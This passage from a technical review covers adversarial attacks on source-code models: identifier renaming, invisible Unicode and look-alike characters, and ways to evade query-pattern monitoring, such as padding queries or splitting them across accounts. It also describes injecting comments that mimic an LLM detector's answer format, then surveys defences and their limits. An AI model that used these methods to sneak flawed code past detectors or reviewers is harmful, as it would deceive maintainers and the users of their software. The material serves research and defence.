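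A language model, GPT-4, gave much harsher ratings. In *Evaluate-and-Purify*, Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had it score successful adversarial examples from 1 to 5, based on how well each name fitted its role and whether an experienced programmer might have chosen it. ALERT's examples averaged 1.94 and MHM's averaged 1.16. Mu and colleagues conclude that more than 80% of the examples from leading renaming attacks, including ALERT, are detectable.

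GPT-4 and the four programmers all rated ALERT's names above MHM's, but they differed on whether ALERT's names are good. This may be partly because the programmers saw only short snippets on which all three attacks could succeed, while GPT-4 judged examples from three tasks and several target models. GPT-4 was also given the original program with the altered one, and a real service would not have the original. The 80% figure covers only attacked programs. A service could use such scores to detect attacks only if ordinary code scored higher, and many honest programmers choose poor names.

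A direct test would mix altered and unaltered programs, give reviewers a normal task such as looking for bugs, and record how often they questioned each kind. None of these studies did that. The closest evidence is from ordinary text. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (Wen, Zhu and Chen, 2024) cites a survey of 378 people which found that existing attacks on text were perceptible.

### Characters that a reader cannot see

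Some changes are invisible. In *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson exploit Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. To support right-to-left scripts such as Arabic and Hebrew, Unicode includes invisible control characters that change the order in which an editor displays the surrounding text. They can make the stored letters "abc" appear as "cba".

A compiler reads characters in the order they are stored, which can differ from the order shown on screen. Most languages accept almost any character inside comments and quoted strings, so an attacker can put control characters there that change the displayed order and make part of a comment look like code, or code look like part of a comment. Boucher and Anderson built working examples in twelve languages, including C, Java and Python.

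Look-alike letters can also hide a change. The Latin H and the Cyrillic Н have the same shape, so two functions can appear to share a name while the compiler treats them as different. This worked in ten of the twelve languages tested, although GNU's C and C++ compilers rejected it. Zero-width characters were less useful in function names because nearly all the compilers reported an error.

*Trojan Source* attacks human readers by using invisible characters to make a program look different from the one that runs. An attacker can use the same characters to mislead a code model instead. The program then does what it appears to do, but the model receives unfamiliar characters.

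Even a careful reader sees few signs of the change. Syntax highlighting may colour a line strangely, or the cursor may jump as it moves, but Boucher and Anderson expect most developers to miss these signs. A program that scans the file can easily detect the change because it compares character numbers instead of shapes. The Latin H is number 72, and the Cyrillic Н is number 1053. A scanner can find the control characters used for reordering by checking the file once against a list of nine numbers.

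Boucher and Anderson also had GitHub search the public code added between January and mid-October 2021 for control characters left open in comments or strings. The search flagged 7,444 of more than a billion commits, or about seven in a million. Of the results, 98.8% were false alarms, such as malformed text in languages written from right to left, but alerts were rare enough that a project could check each one by hand.

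A rule against look-alike letters has to be subtler, since a ban on Cyrillic would also stop Russian programmers from writing comments in their own language. The Rust compiler already warned about names that mix easily confused scripts before Boucher and Anderson reported the problem. After their report, GitHub added a warning about reordering characters, and GitLab and the editor Visual Studio Code began to mark both reordering characters and possible look-alikes.

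Wen, Zhu and Chen tested how such characters affect three OpenAI models. They showed the models JavaScript solutions to programming problems and asked whether each solution matched its description. All the original solutions did, and all three models answered correctly. When the researchers altered 20% of the eligible characters, a GPT-3.5 model from June 2023 was still right 60% to 87% of the time, depending on the kind of character. When they altered all of them, it was right 15% to 68% of the time. GPT-4o was right less than 3% of the time at every level of alteration.

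They interpret GPT-4o's answers as a sign that it detects special characters and rejects the code, but they acknowledge that they can't tell why it answered no. The answer may have been correct, because some of the alterations stored code in reverse or added extra letters followed by backspace characters, so a file could look right on screen without being valid JavaScript. Many of these files therefore don't meet the definition of an adversarial example. All three models are also several generations old.

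### What the operator of a service can see

Renaming a variable well may take hundreds of attempts, and each attempt is a near-copy of the last. A stateful defence stores past queries and looks for this pattern. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes a simple version. The service keeps a user's last k queries and calculates the average distance between these and the next one, q:

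D = (1/k) Σ distance(q, qᵢ).

If D is below a chosen threshold, the service treats the query as part of an attack.

Suppose the distance is the share of tokens that differ, k is 50 and the threshold is 30%. An attacker who tries new names for one variable in the 200-token function changes at most 10% of the tokens each time, so D is at most 10% and the service raises an alarm at the 51st query. A user who submits 51 unrelated functions might have an average distance of 80% and would not trigger the alarm. RNNS, which typically needs hundreds of queries per program, would trigger it long before finishing.

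According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), the service can respond by refusing the query or banning the account. The paper reports that one such defence, Blacklight, cut the success rate of some leading attacks to as low as 0%.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out two weaknesses in defences that compare queries one pair at a time. Harmless queries can also be very similar, and an attacker who knows about the defence can choose the size and direction of each change to stay above the threshold. An attacker on a code model could easily do this by adding a different block of unrelated code to every query, and could also divide the queries among several accounts.

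False alarms are likely to be a greater problem for code than for images. A developer who fixes a function and checks it again sends a near-copy of the previous query, and a completion tool may send one every time the developer pauses while typing. In the example above, a programmer who spent an afternoon on one file would look like the attacker. An operator would need more evidence to distinguish them, such as a long series of versions that differ only in one variable's name.

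These three studies concern machine learning in general, and none of them tested a code service. Yang, Shi and colleagues mention that a large number of queries may be expensive and perhaps suspicious, but did not measure how suspicious. The operator of a code service could therefore plausibly notice a query-based attack, but these studies don't establish how often that would happen. A transfer attack avoids the problem because the operator sees only the final program.

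### What stealth costs the attacker

Attackers who insist on natural names have fewer names to choose from. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) found that attacks with higher success rates generally produced less natural code. The renaming attacks ALERT and ACCENT stayed closer to the original programs than MHM and a method that picks names at random. The paper suggests that odd names may work well because they make the program unlike the code the model saw in training. But it measured naturalness by code similarity and edit distance, so its results show that larger changes succeed more often, not necessarily that odder names do.

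RNNS provides more direct evidence, since it succeeded more often when Zhang, Ma and colleagues removed its limits on the meaning and length of new names. The limits helped hide the change from a reader, but for authorship attribution with CodeBERT they also made the attack need far more queries, which made it easier for an operator to spot.

Using natural-looking names doesn't always weaken an attack so much. In the comparison by Wen, Hu and colleagues, random strings barely did better than ALERT's names, and names chosen by whole-program similarity did better than both, although people might not find those names natural.

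An attacker needs the model to be wrong and nobody to object. Suppose these two outcomes are independent. An attack with strange names that misleads the model 90% of the time but gets past a reviewer only 30% of the time would succeed overall 27% of the time. An attack with natural names that misleads the model 60% of the time and passes review 80% of the time would succeed 48% of the time, although its published success rate would be much lower than the first attack's.

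Which constraints matter most depends on the setting. A malware writer trying to confuse an authorship model may not care how the code reads, because no reviewer has to approve it. Someone proposing a flawed change to an open-source project has to satisfy a reviewer and often several automated checks, but may never need to query the project's own model.

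## What does "physical world" mean when the input is source code?

An altered program can satisfy every reviewer and still fail as an attack if it reaches the model in a form that doesn't mislead it. Researchers who attack image classifiers faced a similar problem with cameras. They call an attack that works on a real object a physical-world attack.

### From a printed pattern to a camera image

*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes digital from physical attacks by what the attacker controls. In a digital attack, the attacker can change any pixel that the model receives. In a physical attack, the attacker can change only things in front of the camera, such as a road sign, and has no access to the camera or the data it sends.

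According to Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, a physical attack can lose strength at two stages. Manufacturing turns the digital pattern into an object, and a low-resolution printer or rough paper can lose some of the detail. Re-sampling turns the object back into pixels, and the result depends on the light, distance, angle and camera. They write the image that reaches the model as

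x + R(M(δ), c),

where x is the original image, δ is the perturbation, M is manufacturing, R is re-sampling and c stands for the conditions at the time. Noise too faint for people to see may not survive both stages, so most physical attacks use visible patches instead. The attacker then aims for a pattern that is "perceptible but not conspicuous".

### How much an attack loses when photographed

In *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Chou and colleagues (2024) measured this loss for five attacks on twelve image classifiers. For the digital test, they altered 1,000 photographs from the ImageNet dataset and chose a random wrong label for each. For the physical test, they printed 100 of the altered images on white paper at 10 cm by 10 cm and photographed them with an iPhone 14 from 10 cm away.

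The table shows how often four of the attacks produced the chosen wrong label. The first figure in each cell is for digital images and the second is for photographs. The attacker used ResNet-50 and VGG-16 as surrogate models but had no access to the internals of the other two models.

| | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ResNet-101 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images classified correctly | 76% / 60% | 72% / 56% | 77% / 62% | 72% / 61% |
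| TPA (patches) | 88% / 41% | 95% / 55% | 10% / 5% | 65% / 39% |
| RFLA (reflected light) | 87% / 44% | 90% / 48% | 25% / 15% | 43% / 27% |
| CleanSheet (altered pixels) | 84% / 46% | 99% / 51% | 51% / 22% | 89% / 35% |
| RFCoA (altered pixels) | 100% / 87% | 99% / 92% | 59% / 38% | 96% / 67% |

The three older attacks' success rates on the surrogate models fell by roughly half. The rate for RFCoA, the paper's own method, fell much less. RFCoA searches for features that still identify the target class when the image is noisy, and blends them into the parts of the image that most affect the classifier's output. Even so, its success rate was only 38% with both the camera and an unfamiliar model, ResNet-101.

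The classifiers were also worse at recognising photographs of unaltered images, so some of the loss comes from lower picture quality in general. The comparison is rough because it uses only 100 photographs per attack, which gives a rate near 50% a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

Moving the camera from 10 cm to 20 cm away lowered the success of all five attacks on the surrogates by another 9 to 11 points. The paper describes patches as steadier than reflected light or CleanSheet when conditions change, but these figures don't support that claim for changes in distance. They also cover only a small part of the conditions a camera on a moving car would encounter.

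### Optimising over expected conditions

The usual remedy is to include the expected conditions in the search for the perturbation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced this approach as Expectation Over Transformation. In its simplest form, the attacker chooses x′ to maximise the average success of f(t(x′)) over transformations t drawn from a set T. Success is either yes or no, which gives the search little guidance, so Athalye and colleagues maximise

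E[log P(y\* | t(x′))] − λ E[d(t(x′), t(x))],

where

- x is the original image and x′ is the altered one;
- t is one possible transformation, such as a rotation, a change of light or added camera noise;
- T is the set of transformations the attacker expects, together with how likely each one is;
- E is the average over transformations drawn from T;
- P(y\* | t(x′)) is the probability that the model f gives to the wrong label y\* after the transformation;
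- d measures the visible difference between the transformed versions of x′ and x;
- λ controls how heavily the attacker penalises that difference.

At each step, the method draws a new batch of random transformations, applies them to the current image, and uses the model's gradients to find a change that helps the attack on average across the batch. For solid objects, each transformation includes rendering the object from a random viewpoint, and each batch contains 40 views.

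In simulation, 1,000 altered images received the chosen wrong label under 96.4% of random transformations on average. Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each.

| Object | Chosen wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
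| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. The altered prints therefore show that an attack can still work through real cameras and from changing viewpoints, although the attackers had white-box access and tested only two objects.

A perturbation generally has to be larger to withstand more conditions. By the paper's measure of colour difference, the average change to simulated 3D objects was about 100 times as large as the change to flat images. The attacker also has to guess T, and the method is not guaranteed to work under conditions outside it.

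### Two meanings for code

Source code usually reaches a model as text rather than through a camera, and copying text doesn't blur it. Pan and colleagues mention the physical world once in their survey of attacks on code models, noting that attacks have spread there from the digital domain. They cite a computer vision survey for this and don't define "physical world" for code.

A "physical-world" attack could mean an attack on code that reaches the model as an image, such as a screenshot or a photograph of a screen. It could also mean an attack on a file that passes through real development tools before the model reads it.

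| | Image of an object | Picture of code | Code file |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker supplies | A printed pattern or object | Code on a screen or on paper | A file in a project |
| What can change it | Light, distance, angle, camera | Font, cropping, compression, camera | Tools that reformat, shorten or combine code |
| What the model receives | Pixels | Pixels | Text, split into tokens |

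The second meaning covers far more of the attacks on code models, because most of them alter text. It also keeps the distinction Guesmi and colleagues make, since a contributor to a project controls the file they submit but not the software that prepares it for the model. By this definition, a physical-world attack on code is one that works under the conditions of real use, even if nothing physical is involved.

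### Code as a picture

A vision-language model accepts both images and text, so a developer can show it a screenshot of code and ask what the code does. If the model reads the screenshot correctly, a misleading variable name can influence the model much as it would in a text file.

In a screenshot, zero-width characters and look-alike letters lose their effect on the model, because the image contains only shapes, not character codes. Control characters that reorder the displayed code may become more effective, because the screenshot shows only the misleading order.

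An attacker could also leave the program unchanged and add a faint pattern to the picture. This can't break the program, but it works only if someone gives the model that particular picture.

Wang, Chou and colleagues tested 100 of their altered images on two vision-language models, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the chosen wrong label or a synonym. With ordinary prompts, 32% to 44% of attacks succeeded. Adding the wrong label or related words to the prompt raised this to between 50% and 65%. However, a prompt that names an object may lead a model to mention it even if the picture doesn't show it, so a fair test would also use these prompts with unaltered images.

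These were ordinary images, so the rates may not carry over to pictures of code. Recognising an object depends on its overall appearance, whereas reading code requires telling small characters apart, and mistaking `<` for `>` reverses a condition. The comparison of evasion attacks in Pan and colleagues' survey includes none on pictures of code.

### Code as a file

Optimising over expected conditions also makes sense for a source file. Here, x′ is the altered program and each t is a transformation it may undergo before reaching the model, including the identity, which leaves it unchanged.

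In the sorting example, the classifier gave "filter" a probability of 0.55 with the dead branch in place and 0.20 with the renaming alone. Suppose the attacker wants the answer "filter" and expects a tool to delete the branch 40% of the time. The average log probability is

0.6 × ln 0.55 + 0.4 × ln 0.20 = −1.00.

Now suppose a different new name, without any dead branch, gives "filter" a probability of 0.51 whether or not the tool runs. Its average is ln 0.51 = −0.67, which is better. An attacker who tested only the original file would choose the dead branch, because 0.55 is higher than 0.51, but one who considered both conditions would choose the new name without it.

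A black-box attacker may have to query the model separately for each condition. If an attack normally takes 734 queries, as RNNS did on average, testing every candidate under four conditions could take up to 2,936.

But the attacker has one advantage over someone who has to fool a camera. A code formatter normally gives the same output every time for the same file and settings, while photographs of the same object vary. An attacker who knows which tools a project uses and can run them can therefore see exactly what will remain of the perturbation before submitting it.

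### Problem-space attacks

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, offer a more precise idea than "physical world". The problem space contains the real objects, such as programs. The feature space contains the numbers that represent those objects inside a model. A problem-space attack has to produce a real object, and the researcher has to state in advance which conditions it must meet:

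- **Available transformations:** which changes the attacker can make, such as adding code but not deleting it.
- **Preserved semantics:** which behaviour must stay the same, and which tests check this.
- **Plausibility:** what makes the result look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** which automatic steps, apart from the model itself, the change must survive.

By definition, an adversarial example must be a working program that behaves like the original. Plausibility and robustness to preprocessing are additional requirements. The altered sorting function may fail both, because a reviewer may question its dead branch and a tool may remove it.

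Pierazzi and colleagues define robustness with an equation. If Λ is the set of expected preprocessing steps, then every step A in Λ must satisfy

A(x′) = x′.

The steps must therefore leave the altered program exactly as it was, which is stricter than an attacker needs. The attack only needs the model to give a wrong answer for A(x′). For example, if the attacker renames a variable and a tool then deletes an ordinary comment, the program has changed and fails the equation, but the misleading name is still there.

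The result also depends on what the researcher includes in Λ. An attack that survives a formatter may not survive a tool that removes unused code. A study can therefore meet all four conditions but leave out a step that a real product applies.

Some changes are poor choices for an attacker because they are easy to undo. Pierazzi and colleagues note that Quiring and colleagues left layout, such as tabs and spaces, out of their authorship attack for this reason. They also criticise an earlier attack on Android malware that only added entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components, because a check for unused permissions could find and remove such entries.

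### Why a misleading vector may not have a program

An attack in the feature space directly changes the numbers that represent a program to the model. Suppose a simple classifier represents a program by its counts of `for` loops, `while` loops and function calls. The original sorting function has two `for` loops and five calls. An optimiser finds that the classifier would answer "filter" if the number of `for` loops fell to zero and nothing else changed.

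The attacker still has to write that program. They can replace both `for` loops with `while` loops, but this also removes the two calls to `range`.

| Version | `for` loops | `while` loops | Function calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Vector the optimiser wants | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Rewritten program | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The rewritten program's feature vector differs from the desired one by (0, +2, −2). Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned differences side-effect features. They can change the model's output in either direction, and the attacker usually can't calculate their effect in advance. If the optimiser treats the counts as real numbers, its target might include 0.4 of a loop, which no program can have.

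A list of tokens looks like a program, but edits to it can still fail when the list is turned into source code. An attack may rename a variable in only one place, as CodeAttack can, which can break the program. It may also put the tokens `to` and `tal` side by side. When the attacker saves the file, these become `total`. If the model's tokeniser reads that as a single token, the model receives a different list from the one the attacker tested.

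Changes to vectors are still useful for training, even if no program matches the altered vectors. Pan and colleagues describe a defence that makes small changes to the vectors of a program's tokens and trains the model to give the right answer anyway, which can make the model more stable.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if some permitted change to the vector misleads the model. This condition alone doesn't guarantee an attack, but they also prove that one must exist if the attacker can turn every permitted vector into a valid object as well. Attackers can nearly do this with digital images, where they can set each pixel separately, but not with code, where one edit often changes several features at once.

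A defender can use the first result to rule out attacks. If no permitted vector misleads the model, no real program will either, as long as the permitted vectors include those of every program the attacker could write. For an attacker, a misleading vector is only a sign that a suitable program might exist.

Pierazzi and colleagues also showed that attacks on real software can meet all four conditions they set. Using about 170,000 Android apps, they attacked DREBIN, a malware classifier that checks which components an app contains, such as permissions and web addresses. Their method finds a component in a harmless app that would make malware look safer. It then copies the code that uses this component, the functions that this code calls, and the statements that prepare its inputs into the malicious app. It deletes nothing, so the malicious functions stay in place.

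The method automatically produced thousands of apps that evaded detection, in a few minutes each on average. It also evaded a version of DREBIN designed to resist such attacks. But the attackers knew everything about the classifier, and DREBIN is a linear model rather than a neural network. The experiment therefore shows that problem-space attacks on software are practical, but it doesn't show how often a black-box attack on a code model would succeed.

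## What can undo an attack before it reaches the model, or blunt it there?

Ordinary development tools may process a file several times before a code model reads it, and some of them happen to remove adversarial perturbations. Developers can also add steps specifically to remove perturbations, or train the model to resist them.

### From the file to the model

A real service may use only some of the steps in this table.

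| Step | What it usually removes | What usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Odd spacing and line breaks | Names, comments, dead code, rewritten loops |
| Comment removal | Text in comments | Names, dead code, rewritten loops |
| Minification, which shortens code for faster download | Comments, local names, some dead code | Names that other files use, text in strings |
| Compilation | Comments, most local names, much dead code | Changes that produce different machine code |
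| Splitting into functions | Changes in other functions | Changes inside the function |
| Truncation to the model's context limit | Everything past the cut | Everything before it |
| Retrieval of relevant passages from a project | Passages the search doesn't select | Passages it selects |
| The surrounding prompt | Nothing | Everything, though instructions may weaken the effect |

Sun and colleagues tested their attacks after stripping comments and preprocessor directives from C and C++ functions before passing them to vulnerability detectors. The success rate fell to zero for strings hidden in comments, macro names and `#ifdef` blocks, but the stripping did not change renamed identifiers or dead branches.

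This step also changes a lot of unattacked code, since 57.0% of the functions contained comments and 12.8% contained directives. Directives can hold information that a detector needs, such as the size of a buffer. On unattacked code, removing comments raised the number of flaws that Llama3.1-8B found from 1,552 to 1,685. That is an improvement only if the model didn't also flag more functions without flaws.

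Minification normally gives local variables short names such as `a` and `b`, whatever the programmer called them, so it undoes a local renaming completely. Pan and colleagues point out that a compiler can also remove renamed identifiers used as backdoor triggers, and that its optimiser may delete dead-code triggers. The same should apply to evasion attacks that use these edits.

But compilation doesn't protect every model that reads compiled programs. *Fool Me If You Can* (2026) tested models that judge whether two pieces of compiled code are similar, using 9,565 altered versions of 620 programs. How well a model resisted these changes depended heavily on its design, including how it preprocessed the code. Well-designed attacks could often succeed with very small edits.

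Splitting a file into functions can separate the perturbation from the code it is meant to affect. In an example from Yefet and colleagues, GGNN had to choose the right variable to fill a gap in a C# method called `Equals`. Renaming a local variable in a different method made GGNN choose the wrong one. If a tool had sent the model only `Equals`, this attack would have failed.

Whether truncation removes an attack depends on where the attacker's changes are in the file. A tool that keeps the first 4,096 tokens of a 6,000-token file drops a dead branch at the end but keeps a renamed variable wherever it occurs before the cut. In tests by Sun and colleagues, comments at the end of a function misled Llama3.1-8B and CodeAstra more often than comments at the start, but an attacker who expects truncation might still prefer the start. Truncation can also help an attacker, because a long insertion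 near the top of a file may push the flawed lines past the limit.

A model that uses retrieval may receive passages from other files along with the altered code. These could supply evidence that the attacker doesn't control, such as an unaltered function that calls the altered one. More text alone may not help much. Sun and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.17 to −0.02) between a function's length and an attack's success, although they tested single functions, not collections of files.

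Instructions in the prompt can change how the model treats adversarial code, though they don't remove it. In the transfer tests described earlier, instructions to ignore print statements and unreachable code made some attacks less effective. But an attacker can also imitate the answer format that the prompt specifies. When Sun and colleagues added a comment that copied the detector's answer format, the attack succeeded 55% to 99% of the time, without any optimisation.

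### What partial survival does to the success rate

Suppose a renaming attack misleads a classifier on 60% of files when they arrive unchanged. Half of all files first pass through a step that resets local names, and the attack then succeeds on only 5% of them. The overall success rate is

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 5% = 32.5%.

The attacker may not have caused all of the remaining 5%. Some could come from function names that the step leaves alone, but some could come from the step itself, because a classifier that relies on names may make mistakes once the step removes them. A researcher would have to run unaltered files through the same step to separate the two.

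The average also hides a difference between projects. If each project either always resets names or never does, the attack succeeds 5% of the time in projects that reset them and 60% of the time in those that don't.

Combining perturbations makes the attack less dependent on any one step. For example, if adding a dead branch raises the success rate on files with reset names from 5% to 25% and leaves the rate on other files unchanged, the overall rate rises to 42.5%.

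### Standard names and dead-code removal

A service can replace each identifier with a numbered placeholder. In the sorting example, `items` in the original and `lines` in the altered version would both become `v0`, so renaming alone would have no effect.

The service replaces names with placeholders only in the model's copy of the program, so other files that use the original names still work. It must keep the names of library functions, because replacing `sort` with `f3` would hide what the program does. Summarisation and completion tools would also have to change any placeholders in the answer back to the original names.

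Giving variables standard names doesn't undo structural changes. If the service numbers them in order of appearance, an unused variable inserted at the top of a function turns the old `v0` into `v1` and shifts every later name. The service should therefore remove dead code before it numbers the variables.

Dead code can be hard to remove safely. A tool can easily delete a branch whose condition is the constant `false`, but deleting the branch in the sorting example requires knowing that a list's length can't be negative. An attacker can write conditions that are much harder to analyse. Yefet and colleagues point out that detecting unreachable code is undecidable in general, so a tool must either leave some dead code in place or risk deleting code that the program needs.

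A language model might standardise more than names. *SemRep* (2026), which trains a model on rewrites that preserve behaviour, suggests that such a model could convert altered code into a standard form before working on it. The rewrite would have to preserve the program's behaviour, including any flaw that a detector is supposed to find.

### Flagging unusual names

A service can replace only a variable name that doesn't fit the rest of the function, rather than every name. For code2vec, Yefet and colleagues find the variable whose name vector is furthest from the average vector of the other names and values in the function. If the distance is more than 2.7, they replace the name with an "unknown" symbol.

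If vectors had only two numbers and the average were (1, 1), a variable at (2, 2) would be 1.4 away and keep its name, while one at (4, 2) would be 3.2 away and lose it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also hides more names that no attacker chose.

Mu and colleagues built EP-Shield from a seven-billion-parameter language model to evaluate how well names suit the code. They trained it on more than 50,000 altered programs that GPT-4 had scored for naturalness and about 46,000 that GPT-4 had repaired. EP-Shield can score a program from 1 to 5, or replace unsuitable names with better ones so that the target model can make a new prediction.

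If a service flags every program that scores 2 or less as an attack, it wrongly flags between 3.91% and 9.47% of ordinary programs, depending on the task. If it also flags programs that score 3, that rises to between 7.29% and 16.76%.

Even the lower false-alarm rates are a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 files contain an attack and the service catches 9 of them. At the 6.07% false-alarm rate that Mu and colleagues measured on clone-detection code, it would also flag about 606 honest files, so only about 1.5% of its alarms would be real. Repairing the names does less harm than rejecting the file, because an honest programmer may never notice that the model read a version with different names. But the repair can still turn a right answer into a wrong one. The EP-Shield tests measure how often it corrects wrong answers on altered code, but not how often it causes them on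 ordinary code.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the model instead of its input. Ordinary training looks for weights that make as few mistakes as possible on the training programs. Adversarial training looks for weights that do well even after each program has undergone the worst permitted change. Pan and colleagues write this goal as

min over θ of Σᵢ max over σ of L(f_θ(xᵢ + σ), yᵢ),

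where

- θ stands for the model's weights;
- xᵢ is a training program and yᵢ is its correct label;
- σ is a permitted change that preserves the program's behaviour;
- L is the loss, which is larger the further the model is from the correct answer.

The maximum plays the attacker's part by choosing the most harmful change for the current weights. The minimum then adjusts the weights to reduce the harm. Suppose there are only two possible sets of weights and one program, which an attacker can rename in two ways. These are the losses:

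| | Original | First renaming | Second renaming | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Weights B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Ordinary training picks A because its loss on the original program is lower. Training equally on all three versions also picks A because its average loss is lower. Adversarial training picks B because its worst-case loss is lower, even though its loss on the original program is higher.

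In practice, nobody can calculate the maximum, since even a short function has too many valid variants. Pan and colleagues describe methods that solve the problem exactly or bound the worst loss, but consider them too computationally demanding for code. Developers instead run an attack during training and treat the most harmful change it finds as the worst case, so the model may remain vulnerable to changes that the attack misses. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) warns of this and adds that training on poorly chosen changes can make a model worse at ordinary code.

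Other methods pre-train a model to treat equivalent versions of a program alike. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) uses contrastive learning, which moves the vectors of equivalent programs closer together and those of different programs further apart. The training covers renamed variables, rewritten loops and reversed branches, but not dead code.

*Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) gives some evidence for this approach. Most of the detectors it tested did worse on transformed code, but the performance of UniXcoder, whose pre-training includes contrastive learning, fell by only 0.1% on average. This is encouraging for code that programmers happen to write differently. It is weaker evidence of robustness to attacks, because a model can do well on average and still fail badly on the change an attacker picks, as with weights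 A in the table.

### What the early defences cost

Yefet and colleagues compared several of these defences on code2vec. In the table, the renaming attack changes one variable, and the dead-code attack adds one unused variable with a carefully chosen name. The F1 score combines the share of the model's predictions that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

| Defence | F1 on unaltered code | Renaming succeeds | Dead code succeeds |
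|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 94.0% | 77.2% |
| Hide all variable names | 80.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Hide all variable names and retrain | 90.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Hide the most unusual name | 97.9 | 25.7% | 3.3% |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 31.2% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.1 | 86.4% | 68.9% |
| Limit the model to 10,000 known names | 92.7 | 93.4% | 68.9% |

The undefended model scores 100 because the test included only programs it had classified correctly. The other scores therefore measure how many of those correct answers each defence lost, but not whether it fixed any of the model's original mistakes.

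Hiding all the names stopped both attacks because they worked only through names. It lowered performance by 20 points for a model trained with names, and by about half that after the model was retrained without them. Hiding the names left the unused variable in the program, so a different kind of dead code might still have misled the model.

Hiding only the most unusual name preserved most of the model's accuracy, but how well it blocked attacks depended on the label the attacker wanted. The defence cut the success rate of targeted renaming from 89.6% to almost zero for the label "mergeFrom", but only from 44.4% to 39.7% for "load". Names that lead the model to predict "load" may not look unusual in most functions.

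Adversarial training took about three times as long as ordinary training. Adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a finished model for one more pass on altered programs alone, was faster but gave lower accuracy and weaker protection. These results come from one small, older network.

### Protection against attacks not seen in training

Mu and colleagues tested whether newer defences also work against attacks they were not trained on. They trained EP-Shield on examples from four renaming attacks, including MHM and ALERT, then tested it on examples from RNNS and compared it with adversarially fine-tuned models. Each figure below is the share of successful attacks on vulnerability detection for which the defence restored the right answer.

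| Target model | Fine-tuning, four attacks | Fine-tuning, RNNS | EP-Shield, four attacks | EP-Shield, RNNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 92.2% | 73.0% | 95.9% | 99.5% |
| CodeGPT | 88.5% | 66.0% | 93.4% | 97.3% |
| PLBART | 87.5% | 82.4% | 87.2% | 87.3% |

Fine-tuning gave 5 to 22 percentage points less protection against RNNS on all three models. EP-Shield did at least as well as before. It looks for names that don't suit the code, so it depends less on which search produced them.

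RNNS is still a renaming attack, so it is only a modest test of how EP-Shield handles unfamiliar attacks. EP-Shield repairs only names and would leave a dead branch or a rewritten loop in place. It also did less well on authorship attribution, a task absent from its training. There it restored 69% to 77% of CodeBERT's answers, which was still more than the 58% to 65% restored by fine-tuning. Replacing odd names with conventional ones may erase some of the habits that identify an author.

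Fine-tuning was also unreliable on familiar attacks. For clone detection, it restored about 90% of CodeBERT's and PLBART's answers but only 20.8% of CodeGPT's. EP-Shield restored more than 98% for all three models.

### When the attacker plans for the defence

Most of these tests use examples built against an undefended model. An adapted attack includes the defence in its search. If g is the defence and f is the model, the attacker looks for a program x′ that makes f(g(x′)) wrong, much as an attacker can optimise for the tools likely to process a file.

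A black-box attacker may adapt to a defence without knowing it exists. If they query the protected service, every answer already reflects the defence, so a search such as MHM or ALERT will keep the changes that get past it. Testing a defence only on adversarial examples already made against the undefended model amounts to testing a transfer attack, and may make the defence look stronger than it is.

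Yefet and colleagues assumed that the attacker can't see the defences in front of the model, so they did not test an attack adapted to the search for unusual names. Such an attack could skip any name more than 2.7 from the average. They tested adversarial training harder, because the attack follows the retrained model's own gradients.

Mu and colleagues did not run adapted attacks against EP-Shield either, but they suggest that attackers could use its naturalness score as a constraint. An attack like ALERT can test more than 2,000 versions of a program, and they estimate that scoring them all with GPT-4 would cost about $18. EP-Shield is much cheaper for a defender, but an attacker with a copy could use it just as cheaply to discard suspicious names before sending anything.

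Sun and colleagues tested a defence that makes five copies of a program, randomly renames up to two identifiers in each, and takes the detector's majority answer. It lowered the success rate of names optimised on the target by only 8.9 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 2.7 for CodeAstra and 1.6 for StarCoder2-15B. The attacker hardly needs to adapt, because the harmful name usually remains in most of the copies. If a function has ten identifiers and each copy changes two, the harmful name is replaced in at least three of the five copies only about 6% of the time.

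Sun and colleagues adapted their attack to adversarial fine-tuning. They trained Llama3.1-8B on altered functions that covered all five places where the attack hides strings, then optimised new strings against the retrained model.

| Place | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, with new strings |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | 42.01% | 0.16% |
| `#ifdef` block | 99.03% | 0.00% |
| Macro name | 65.46% | 16.91% |
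| Dead branch | 86.66% | 68.20% |
| Identifier | 43.49% | 89.56% |

The training worked well against comments and `#ifdef` blocks, but renaming became about twice as effective, even though the training had included renamed functions. The 46-point rise is far larger than the variation between repeated runs, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The retrained model may have learned to ignore text that never runs and to rely more on names, although the experiment doesn't test this.

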